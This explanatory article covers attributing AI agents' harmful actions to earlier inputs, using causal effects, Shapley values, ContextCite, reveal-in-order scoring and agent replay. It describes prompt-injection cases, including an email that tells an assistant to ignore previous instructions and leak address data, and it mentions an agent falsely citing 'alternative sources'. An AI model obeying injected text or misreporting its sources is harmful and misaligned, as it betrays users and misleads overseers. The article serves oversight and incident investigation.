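# Tracing an AI agent's late actions to the earlier observations that caused them

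## What does it mean for an earlier observation to cause a later action?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. When an agent does something harmful, its operators usually have a log of what it received and did. The log may have hundreds of entries, and the operators want to know which entries led to the harmful action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem trajectory attribution.

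A trajectory is the full ordered record of one run: the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A component is any part of that record that can be scored separately, such as a message, a reasoning step or a tool result. Observations are the components that reach the agent from outside, including user messages, retrieved documents and stored memories. The target action is the late action whose cause investigators want to find. An early observation can influence it by two routes. The model may draw on the observation directly when it acts, or the observation may affect the action through what the agent wrote and did in between. A test that detects one route can miss the other.

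### How an agent arrives at an action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a typical agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, works. Codex builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the language model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Codex sends the whole history each time, so all the information the model has about the task at a given step is in the text it receives, its context. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of which is encrypted, and continues from that list.

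Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, put the same process in symbols. At step t the agent draws its action from

a_t ~ π_θ( · | H_t ), where H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t).

The o's are observations, the a's are the agent's own earlier actions and reasoning, θ is the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and π_θ gives the probability of each possible next action. The formula leaves out the true state of the world because an agent acts on its history of observations, as *Represented but Not Used* (2026) sets out, and does not see the environment directly. Whether a supplier has really changed banks affects the agent only if some text in its context bears on that question.

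An agent's next action depends on the context, the model's weights and chance, which here includes small numerical variations in the computers that run the model. An investigator with the record and the model can therefore test questions of cause by keeping the weights fixed, changing one part of the context and measuring how the probability of the target action changes. Such an experiment is rarely possible when the question is why a person did something.

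An observation can be in an agent's context without causing its later actions. *Agent-Omit* (2026) hypothesizes that old observations become redundant, as outdated search results do when the agent writes its final summary, and tests this by omitting the thought or the observation of a single turn and letting the agent continue. An observation that does affect an action may do so through later text, even within a single step. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) examines an agent that issues a command to move a file, using patching, which means copying internal signals from one run of the model into another. Patching the first observation had its largest effect in the model's earlier layers, and patching the later turns had its largest effect in the middle layers. This pattern is consistent with the model carrying information from the early text forward into its processing of later text.

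### A payments agent and a fraudulent email

In this invented example, an agent pays a company's bills. It reads an email, apparently from a regular supplier, that gives a new bank account, and it records the account in a note to itself. Many steps later, while working through unpaid invoices, it sends money to that account, which belongs to a fraudster. Investigators have the full record and can query the model. Given the record exactly as it stood before the transfer, the model makes the transfer with probability 0.80, or about eighty times in a hundred fresh samples. The investigators then try four changes.

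| What the investigators do | Probability of the transfer |
|---|---|
| Leave the record as it was | 0.80 |
| Delete the email, keep everything else | 0.78 |
| Delete the note, keep everything else | 0.70 |
| Delete both | 0.05 |
| Neutralise the email and let the agent run on afresh from there | 0.04 |

Neutralising the email means replacing the new bank details with something harmless. In the first four rows, the investigators edit a finished text and ask how likely the transfer is as the next action. In the last row, the agent instead makes all its later decisions again, and because it has read nothing about a new account, it never writes the note.

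The direct effect of a component is the change in the target action when investigators alter that component and keep the rest of the record fixed. The email's direct effect is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. The total effect is the change when they alter the component and re-run everything after it. The email's total effect is 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, assuming that an agent re-run with the email intact would write the same note and again reach 0.80. An investigator who relied on the direct effect would rank the email below the note, whose direct effect is 0.10, and would probably dismiss the email, even though its total effect accounts for almost the whole risk of the transfer.

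The note explains the gap because it is a mediator, a later component that carries an earlier observation's influence forward. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, observes that a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, purely because it changed the choice made at a later step. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about agents that play games against each other. Altering an action changes the history behind every later decision, so a test that does not regenerate the later play may miss the consequence. Mediators can also be studied in their own right. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) defines one effect for an error's whole influence on later turns and another for the influence of an error that enters only through the component that updates the agent's memory.

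### Interventions and the "do" operation

Both effects have exact definitions in the theory of structural causal models. Such a model is a list of variables, each with a rule for how its immediate causes set its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone has pressed it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and leaving every other rule unchanged. For example, if someone uses kerosene and a match to set the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to develop the theory, writes such an intervention as do(flame = low).

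The payments agent needs three variables. The email comes from outside, the note depends on the email and chance, and the transfer depends on the email, the note and chance. For the total effect the investigators override the email alone and let the rule for the note keep working. For the direct effect they override both:

Total effect = P(transfer | do(email as sent)) − P(transfer | do(email neutral)) = 0.76

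Direct effect = P(transfer | do(email as sent, note as written)) − P(transfer | do(email absent, note as written)) = 0.02

The second figure depends on the state in which the investigators hold the note. If they hold it absent, the email's direct effect becomes 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if the aspirin is held at zero, but it does if the aspirin is held at some other dose. When the question concerns one harmful run, the obvious choice is to hold later steps as they actually were. Mahale does this and gets 0.02.

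That choice creates a record that the agent would hardly ever produce, such as one with a note about an email that never arrived. Mahale measures this problem in a simulated four-step chain whose last step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. Once the investigator has changed the earlier step, the chain would produce the recorded last step only about 10% of the time.

Whether an influence is direct also depends on how investigators divide up the record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an influence is direct only relative to a chosen set of variables, and adding a variable can make a direct cause indirect. If the investigators treat the email and the note as a single component, that component's direct effect is 0.75. In practice, Chen and colleagues merge each tool call with its result into one component, whereas Qian and colleagues score the two separately.

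Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Pearl cites a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis directly while also preventing some cases by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. In Mahale's similar example, a retrieved document supports approving an application but also leads a later checking step to raise a flag. Deleting the document from the finished record could make approval less likely, while re-running the agent without it could make approval more likely.

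### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. It is sufficient if its presence is enough to bring the outcome about. In the finished record, neither the email nor the note is necessary, since the transfer remains likely after investigators delete either one. Each is close to sufficient, because the email alone raises the probability of the transfer from 0.05 with neither present to 0.70, and the note alone raises it to 0.78. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and any method that checks one candidate at a time fails in such cases.

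Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, turn the two ideas into numbers. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would have failed to occur without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent. Write p₁ for the probability of the outcome with the cause and p₀ for its probability without. Then

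PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

These formulas assume that no hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome, which investigators ensure by setting the email themselves. They also assume that the cause never prevents an outcome that would otherwise have happened. If it sometimes does, the formula for PN gives only a lower bound. With the figures from re-running, the email's PN is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95 and its PS is 0.76 / 0.96, or about 0.79. With the figures from the fixed record, PN falls to 0.025 and PS to about 0.09. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often required a cause to at least double the risk. The email increases the risk twentyfold when measured by re-running, but by less than 3% when measured by deleting it from the fixed record.

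A total effect can also mislead. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives two standard ways that test breaks down: preemption, which is the pattern here, and overdetermination. Suppose a second copy of the fraudulent message sits in a supplier portal, which the payments agent would have opened only if its notes had held no bank details. If the agent is re-run without the email, it finds the second copy and still pays the fraudster. The email's total effect is therefore close to zero, even though the email caused the payment in the original run.

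Halpern's remedy is to hold chosen facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. Investigators of the payments agent would likewise keep the portal message unread, as it was in the real run, and then neutralise the email. A large total effect is therefore good evidence that an observation was a cause, but a small one does not rule it out until someone has checked for a backup cause.

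Halpern studies actual causation, which links one particular event to another, rather than general causal claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer." An overseer investigating an incident also needs to link particular events. Knowing that a certain kind of email often fools payment agents does not establish whether one such email caused a particular transfer.

### Which input, which mistake, which act

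In a harmful run, it is easy to confuse the input that led to the action, the step that was the mistake, and the step that did the harm. In the payments agent's run, the email led to the transfer, the mistake was the decision to record new bank details without checking them, and the transfer did the harm.

Much of the research on failed agent runs is about finding the agent's mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as an agent's action whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one, and selects the earliest if there are several. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, in a transcript made up of agents' outputs. Only agents' own steps qualify under these definitions, so an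 incoming email is excluded however much it influenced the agent.

The search for a mistake also needs a failure to start from. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a customer asks for news of a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned good feedback. The customer is pleased, so there is no visible failure to prompt a search.

The step that carries out the harm is the easiest to find but often the least informative. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which presents a method for re-running agents from an altered step, gives an example in which the call that issues an improper refund follows mechanically from a decision one step earlier. Shah's rule looks for the last point at which a fresh decision would still change the outcome. Across 60 runs of Mahale's simulated chain, it always selected the executing tool call. Mahale's measure,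 which looks for the step whose own action made the difference, selected the earlier retrieval in 52 of those runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible because they answer different questions.

Chen and colleagues build the separation into their labels. Every trajectory in their collection has one primary cause. Some harmful trajectories also have an attack chain, through which hostile influence spreads, and an execution chain, through which the agent carries out the harm. In one example, an instruction in the agent's persistent memory leads it to disclose banking records. The memory is the primary cause, and the tool operations between it and the disclosure form the execution chain. When an agent encounters a planted instruction but still completes the user's task, they label the user's request as the cause and the planted text as a distractor.

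Even the question about inputs needs a precisely defined target action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cancels a flight booking. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's original request. In the payments case, an unpaid invoice likewise explains why the agent paid anyone, and the email explains why it paid this account. If the investigators had defined the target action as "pays the supplier's invoice", neutralising the email might have changed nothing, since the agent would still have paid the invoice, using the old account.

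An overseer needs to know which input caused the transfer because the remedy depends on it. Blocking the transfer leaves the email in the inbox, where another agent may read it. If someone deletes the note, the agent can write it again on the next run. An instruction to verify new bank details would correct the mistake, but it would not reveal that an outsider is trying to steer the company's agents or which other runs received the same message. If no change to the inputs lowers the probability of the transfer, the overseer has reason to suspect the model itself, in which case deleting emails will not help.

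Regulation adds another reason. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, lets people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, such as credit assessments, demand an explanation of the system's role from the deployer, the organisation that used it to reach the decision. Mahale does not read the article as requiring an account of individual components. The Act also requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to investigate the causes of serious incidents. But its logging requirements for these systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require anyone to keep the records that these explanations and investigations would draw on.

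## Can the cause be found by removing parts of the record?

The investigators of the payments agent first removed part of the finished record and checked whether the model would still make the transfer. Several attribution methods work this way, and none of them reruns the agent. They need only the record and a model that can compute the probability of a given piece of text. They differ in which parts they remove and in what combinations.

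### Deleting one component at a time

Leave-one-out removal scores each component by how far the log-probability of the target action falls when that component alone is missing:

s_i = log p(action | whole record) − log p(action | whole record without component i)

Investigators feed the whole record to the model and measure the probability of the action it took. They then delete one component at a time, measuring the probability again and restoring the component before deleting the next. The model generates no new text during this process. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a probability based on everything before it. The log-probability of a recorded action is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues divide that sum by the number of tokens, which makes long and short actions comparable but doesn't change the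 ranking of components within one trajectory. On a log scale, a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 counts as much as one from 0.02 to 0.01, because both halve the probability.

Scoring the n components of a record takes n + 1 passes through the model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes ways to approximate the scores with less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the model responds smoothly enough as parts of the prompt are gradually faded out, the number of passes needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the prompt's length.

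Even a perfectly measured leave-one-out score can mislead. In the payments example, using natural logarithms, the email scores ln 0.80 − ln 0.78 = 0.03 and the note scores ln 0.80 − ln 0.70 = 0.13. These scores add up to about 0.16, but deleting both the email and the note produces a drop of ln 0.80 − ln 0.05 = 2.77, about 17 times as large.

### Deleting many components at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove parts of the context in random combinations. Their method, also called ContextCite, has four steps:

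1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability one half, delete the rest, and compute the probability p of the original response. Repeat with fresh random choices.
3. Convert each p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit the linear model logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_n v_n, where v_i is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was not. The weights w_i are the attribution scores.

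The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it allows a good fit from few samples. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Using 32 random deletions, ContextCite identified two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

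Across three question-answering and summarisation datasets, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat the alternatives that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried, including leave-one-out. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one of the misses, they had inserted a string of characters into an encyclopedia article to make the model refuse to summarise it, but ContextCite pointed to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise that article even without the planted string, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause and the researchers' label was wrong.

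These tests concern single answers about documents. The model received all its sources together, so it had not acted on some before reading others.

### Showing the record in order

Qian and colleagues build their method around the order of an agent's record. Their first stage starts with the opening component and adds the others one at a time. After each addition it measures how probable the final action has become, and it credits the new component with the change:

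g_i = log p(action | first i components) − log p(action | first i − 1 components)

The gains add up to the total rise in log-probability from the first component to the last. The note does not yet exist when the email appears, so it cannot make the email look unnecessary. If the investigators keep the rest of the payments record in place and reveal only these two components in order, the gain is ln 0.70 − ln 0.05 = 2.64 for the email and 0.13 for the note.

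The second stage looks inside the components with the highest gains and scores their sentences. Let C be the record up to and including the chosen component, and s one of its sentences. Two quantities go into the score:

Drop(s) = log p(action | C) − log p(action | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | C)

Drop is leave-one-out removal at the level of sentences, and it measures whether the sentence was necessary. Hold measures whether the sentence is sufficient without anything around it. Qian and colleagues add the two, and the term for the full record cancels:

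Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | C without s)

The combined score thus compares the sentence alone with everything else. This helps when two sentences contain the same information. Drop is then close to zero for both, as it is for a sentence with no influence, but Hold distinguishes them from such a sentence because either could prompt the action alone.

### A test on eight trajectories

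Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories. They designed seven themselves and took one from GAIA, a public collection of questions for AI assistants. The agent's stored memory drives the action in three cases, and its tools drive it in the other five. Four of the trajectories show ordinary, acceptable behaviour. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, both produced the trajectories and computed the scores, so the researchers always had access to the model that acted.

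The case closest to a security incident involves a personal assistant with access to private email and account details. The user asks it to read the latest message about a project. The message contains a prompt injection, which is text written to be obeyed as an instruction. It tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and send the user's Amazon address data to an outsider, and the assistant does. The first stage gave its highest score to the tool result containing the email, and the second scored the injected instruction well above the surrounding text.

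In a case less like an attack, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest score goes to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another, an agent fails to find a report online but writes a training manual anyway, referring to "alternative sources". The scores point to the user's request, which had described the report's findings in detail, and this shows that the claim about sources was false.

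In two of the benign cases, the highest-scoring component is something the agent itself produced. In one, a fitness coach recommends gentle exercise because the user had reported a knee injury, but the coach's earlier reply to that report scores highest. In the other, a delivery agent moves a parcel into a garage after the user warns of a rainstorm, but the step in which the agent updates its memory scores highest. These components probably score highest because their wording resembles that of the final action, which makes that exact text more probable. An overseer looking for the outside source would have to trace back one more step.

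To compare the methods, the researchers had five people mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five marked. Hit@1 here is the share of tests in which a method's top-ranked sentence was one of those kept. The combined drop-and-hold score reached a Hit@1 of 0.94, against 0.81 for both leave-one-out and ContextCite.

Those figures are weak evidence that drop-and-hold is better. They are exactly 15/16 and 13/16, which suggests that the researchers scored sixteen components drawn from the eight trajectories, in which case the gap is two components. If two equally good methods disagreed on two items, there would be about a 50% chance that the same method was right on both. Even if the sixteen tests were independent, a score of 15 out of 16 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to nearly 100%, and 13 out of 16 with one from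 54% to 96%.

The comparison also covers only the second stage, because every method chose among sentences in components that reveal-in-order scoring had already selected. The figures therefore do not measure how often that first selection is right. Qian and colleagues also do not report removing a top-ranked component and re-running the agent to see whether the action stopped. The human labels record which sentences looked responsible to readers, and a reader and a method can easily agree when a case is built around a conspicuous cause. The components that the researchers single out all fall within the first six steps, whereas a real agent's record may have hundreds. The eight cases show that the method can produce sensible answers, but not how often it does.

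### Redundant sources and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out fails on the payments example because the email and the note were each enough to cause the transfer, so removing only one of them doesn't reveal its influence. Exact duplicates are the extreme case. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that leave-one-out collapses when every agent in a team has an identical clone, because the clone still does the removed agent's work.

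Redundancy is common in agent records because agents keep writing notes, plans and summaries that restate what they have read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a small example of the problem this causes. A model reads that a man was born in 1990 and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence ultimately depends on the source, but ContextCite may find no source for it, because the first sentence stays in place when the source is removed and still supplies the year.

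The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with redundancy by averaging. Imagine adding the components to an empty record in some order and crediting each with the rise it produces on arrival. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_R [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

R runs over every set of components that excludes i, |R| is the number of components in R, and v(R) is the log-probability of the action when only those components are present. The factor in front is the fraction of orderings in which the components in R, and no others, come before i.

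With the rest of the payments record fixed, there are only two orders. If the email comes first it earns 2.64, and if it comes second it earns 0.03. The note earns ln 0.78 − ln 0.05 = 2.75 or 0.13. So

φ(email) = (2.64 + 0.03) / 2 = 1.33

φ(note) = (2.75 + 0.13) / 2 = 1.44

The two values add up to 2.77, the total effect of removing both components. Leave-one-out uses only the credit a component gets when it is added last, and reveal-in-order scoring uses only the credit it gets when components are added in the order they occurred. The table compares the methods on the same four probabilities and adds an irrelevant component that never changes them.

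| Method | Email | Note | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Reveal-in-order | 2.64 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Drop plus hold | −0.11 | 0.11 | −2.77 |
| Shapley value | 1.33 | 1.44 | 0 |
| ContextCite (logit units, no penalty) | 1.96 | 2.37 | 0 |

Only the leave-one-out score makes the email look almost irrelevant. ContextCite avoids this because a quarter of its random records lack both the email and the note, but its linear model fits these data badly. It predicts a transfer probability of 0.48 with the email alone and 0.91 with both, while the true probabilities are 0.70 and 0.80. The model adds a fixed weight for each source, so it cannot represent a second source that adds little once the first is present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking how well the fitted model predicts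 the results of random deletions that were left out of the fitting.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of redundancy by inserting the same malicious instruction at five random places in long documents, which averaged between 10,000 and 18,000 words depending on the dataset. Each method was used to pick the five passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. Only 17% to 21% of the passages picked by leave-one-out contained planted text. The share was 72% to 90% for ContextCite, using 500 random deletions. For Shapley values, it was 68% to 79% when they were estimated from five random orders and 93% to 98% with twenty. The number of samples matters because a random deletion removes all five copies only once in 32 attempts on average. With 32 deletions, the chance that none of them removes all five copies is more than one in three.

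Scoring each passage alone did as well as any other method in that experiment, at 94% to 98%, because any single copy was enough to mislead the model. It does poorly when passages have an effect only in combination. Wang and colleagues planted one text stating Bob's favourite phrase and another telling the model to output it. Scoring passages alone recovered 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM, which combines solo scores, leave-one-out and Shapley values with a faster search, recovered 95%. The Hold score has the same weakness as solo scoring, since it also tests a sentence without its surroundings.

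Shapley averaging gives credit to redundant sources, but it does not show that they are redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical models, either of which achieves the full result alone. Each receives a Shapley value of one half. Two sources that achieve the full result together but nothing alone would also receive one half each. An overseer needs to distinguish these cases, because deleting one source prevents the action only if the action needed both. Leave-one-out has faults, but it does distinguish them, giving each source zero if either is enough and one if both are necessary. The email has a high Shapley value of 1.33 but a leave-one-out score of only 0.03, which suggests that something else in the record duplicates it.

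Investigators can also keep removing sources until the action stops. Wang and colleagues delete the passages their method identifies, then check whether the model still gives the same output. If it does, they run the method again on what remains. With ten planted instructions, they needed about two rounds on average. Removing everything they found cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

None of these calculations shows that the email produced the note. The Shapley value even ranks the note slightly higher than the email. It gives equal weight to the record with only the email and the record with only the note, although a record with only the note would hardly ever occur. Shapley values computed over re-run steps can account for the note's dependence on the email.

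### Records with holes in them

Deleting a component can produce a record unlike those the model normally encounters, such as one containing a tool call with no result. If the probability of the action then falls, the model may be reacting to the missing information or to the strange text. Merging each tool call with its result, as Chen and colleagues do, prevents this particular problem. It is harder to avoid changing the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If someone deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, so the deletion also changes who visits San Francisco.

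One remedy is to replace the component with harmless text of similar form, but this can give a different answer from deleting it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, examined methods meant to identify the words behind a model's classification of a text. They kept each method's top-ranked fifth of the words and either deleted the others or swapped them for words from other examples. They counted how often the chosen words preserved the model's decision better than random selections of the same size. For one model judging the logical relation between two sentences, the chosen words beat the random ones 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and task, the choice between deletion and replacement determined whether the result counted as evidence for the explanation.

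Neither deletion nor replacement is always the stricter test. Deletion tended to give more favourable results on short texts, while replacement usually did on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves little that makes sense. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. Their main tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters and removed individual words, so the gap may be quite different for whole tool results in an agent's record.

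Replacement text also adds information. In the payments case, the investigators could replace the fraudulent email with a routine message, or with one confirming that the supplier's bank details have not changed. The confirmation would contradict the agent's note and might stop the transfer even if the original email had no influence on it. A routine message is safer, and it is better to test several substitutes than only one.

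Removing almost anything from a prompt makes the original output somewhat less likely, so a positive removal score proves little unless it is compared with the effect of random removals. Basu and Chakraborty applied both a standard removal score and a test against random removals to the reasoning steps of ten large commercial models. The two methods disagreed in 44% of 120 settings, and in 92% of those disagreements only the removal score indicated an effect. The payments note's score of 0.13 therefore means little until the investigators know how far the probability falls when they delete unrelated notes of the same length.

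It also matters whether the deleted text is an instruction or evidence. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) points out that deleting a sentence from a passage removes a piece of evidence, while deleting the user's question or part of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) removes the task. If the investigators delete the instruction to pay the company's bills, the transfer becomes unlikely, but they don't learn why the money went to a fraudster. Ranking instructions separately from evidence keeps this effect from pushing the email down the list.

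Another remedy is to let the model write the altered text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied models' written reasoning in decision-making tasks. It found that edits not written by the model had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, in which the researchers drew new continuations from the model and selected those with the property they wanted. Resampling works for an agent's notes and reasoning, but an incoming email is not the model's own text, so investigators still have to write the substitute themselves.

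### The limits of reveal-in-order scoring

Reveal-in-order scoring never leaves a gap in the middle of the record, since every prefix is a record the agent actually had at some point. But when two sources contain the same information, the earlier one receives nearly all the credit. In the payments case this favours the email, which came first and did produce the note. If two unconnected messages had instead given the same fraudulent account, and the agent had ignored the first and acted on the second, the first would still receive the high score. Investigators can detect this error by also computing leave-one-out scores, or correct it by averaging over orders, as the Shapley value does.

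Chen and colleagues' benchmark results fit this pattern. When the agent had done the user's task, the cause was usually the opening request. In these cases, reveal-in-order scoring ranked the labelled cause first 62% of the time, compared with 37% for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did better on unsafe actions (54% compared with 34%) and refusals (70% compared with 15%).

The other weakness is that the method measures the probability of the final action at moments when no agent would take it. The email gained 2.64 when everything else, including the unpaid invoices, was already in view. In the real sequence, the email arrives long before the agent opens any invoice, and the sensible next step is to file it or reply. Suppose the probability of an immediate transfer is 0.001 before the email, 0.002 after it, 0.003 after the note and 0.80 once the invoices appear. The email then gains 0.69, the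 note 0.41 and the invoices 5.59. The invoices have by far the largest gain, although they explain only why the agent paid anyone at all.

The injected email in Qian and colleagues' test avoids this difficulty because it states the harmful action explicitly, so the action becomes likely as soon as the agent reads it. An observation that matters only many steps later doesn't make the action likely right away. Qian and colleagues suggest that other measures could replace log-probability, such as the similarity in meaning between the record so far and the action, but they did not test them. For the payments agent, investigators could track the ratio of the probability of paying the new account to that of paying the old one. Both payments are equally premature when the email arrives, so a change in the ratio would reflect the bank details rather than the timing. A more direct method is to let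 the agent continue from each point and count how often it ends up paying the fraudster, but this requires re-running it.

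## Does re-running the agent from an earlier step give a better answer?

Re-running the payments agent with the fraudulent email neutralised showed the email's total effect, which deleting it from the finished record had missed. But the result of a re-run depends on what the investigators change before they restart the agent. A re-run also requires the agent's tools, websites and accounts to respond again, whereas deleting the email from the record required only a log and a model.

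### How Causal Agent Replay works

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, needs a full log and a rule that scores each outcome between 0 and 1. For the payments agent, the score could be 1 if money reached the fraudster and 0 if it did not. The method has four steps:

1. Rebuild the agent's exact state at step k, including its instructions, its tool descriptions and the whole message history.
2. Make one change at that step.
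3. Let the agent continue to the end K times, because its choices vary from run to run.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run, and compute confidence intervals for the share and for the difference.

Shah defines five possible changes:

| Intervention | What changes at step k | Example from the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The same model chooses again from the same context | The agent decides again whether to record the new account |
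| Force an action | Investigators write the action themselves | The agent phones the supplier |
| Replace an observation | Investigators alter what the agent received | The email contains no new bank details |
| Edit the history | Investigators alter the earlier context | The note disappears before the agent opens the invoices |
| Change the policy | Another model takes over from step k | A different model pays the invoices |

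Researchers investigating harmful model behaviour often edit a prompt and rerun the scenario, which intervenes on the history. Shah's attribution scores instead rely on redrawing the agent's decisions, so they measure how much the outcome depends on each decision, not on what the agent read.

### Redrawing one step redraws all the later ones

Re-running the agent from step k lets it choose again at that step and every later one. An irrelevant early step can then appear important, because restarting there gives the agent a second chance at the later decision that mattered.

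Mahale proves that this error can be as large as the real effect. The simulated chain has an irrelevant opening step, a retrieval, another irrelevant step and a tool call that usually copies the retrieval. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In a run that scored 1, redrawing from either the retrieval or the opening step lowers the expected score by 0.50. The two effects are equal on every run of the chain, so more continuations would not distinguish them.

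Shah's remedy is to select the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. If redrawing from step k changes the outcome but redrawing from any later step does not, the difference must come from the choice at step k. Shah tested the rule on a simulated three-step run in which the middle step decided the outcome, and the rule selected that step.

The selection also depends on K, which has nothing to do with the incident. Consider a variant of the payments case in which the transfer follows in 50% of continuations if the agent is re-run from its decision whether to record the account, and in 95% if it is re-run from the payment decision. With K = 20, about 10 continuations from the recording decision end in a transfer, a clear change from the original run. About 19 continuations from the payment decision end in one, and a standard bootstrap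 interval for that small difference from the original run still includes zero, so the rule selects the recording decision. With K = 200, the interval for the payment decision excludes zero, and the rule selects that decision instead. The switch comes between 60 and 80 continuations.

More computation has therefore moved the supposed cause later, even though the agent and the evidence haven't changed. Investigators can avoid this by setting a minimum effect in advance, such as 20 percentage points. But they would still be finding the last decision that could have prevented the harm, which is why the rule always picked the executing tool call on Mahale's chain.

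Mahale's alternative is to reuse the original run's random draws at the later steps, a technique called common random numbers. The later steps then change only in response to the altered step. On the simulated chain, irrelevant steps score exactly zero, but so does the retrieval on about one run in ten, because its direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancel out. A zero therefore does not prove that a step is irrelevant. The technique also requires control over the model's random sampling, and it is harder to apply once the altered run's text differs from the original's.

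### Two steps that cause harm together

Sometimes a failure happens only when the agent makes two mistakes. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible, and their separate effects add up to more than the total effect. Shah handles this by computing Shapley values over re-runs. The method keeps the original actions at some steps, samples new actions at the others, and records how often the outcome is bad. A step's Shapley value is the average rise in that rate when the step keeps its original action instead of getting a new one.

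In Shah's test, a simulated run ended badly only if two steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The estimated values for the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. That total implies that each of the two relevant steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The rate of bad outcomes is then 0.09 when both are redrawn and 1 when both are held fixed, and splitting the difference equally gives each step 0.455. Re-running from each step separately would instead give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61.

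The test confirms that the calculation works on simple random variables with a known structure. It does not measure how often the method finds the cause when a language model makes the decisions.

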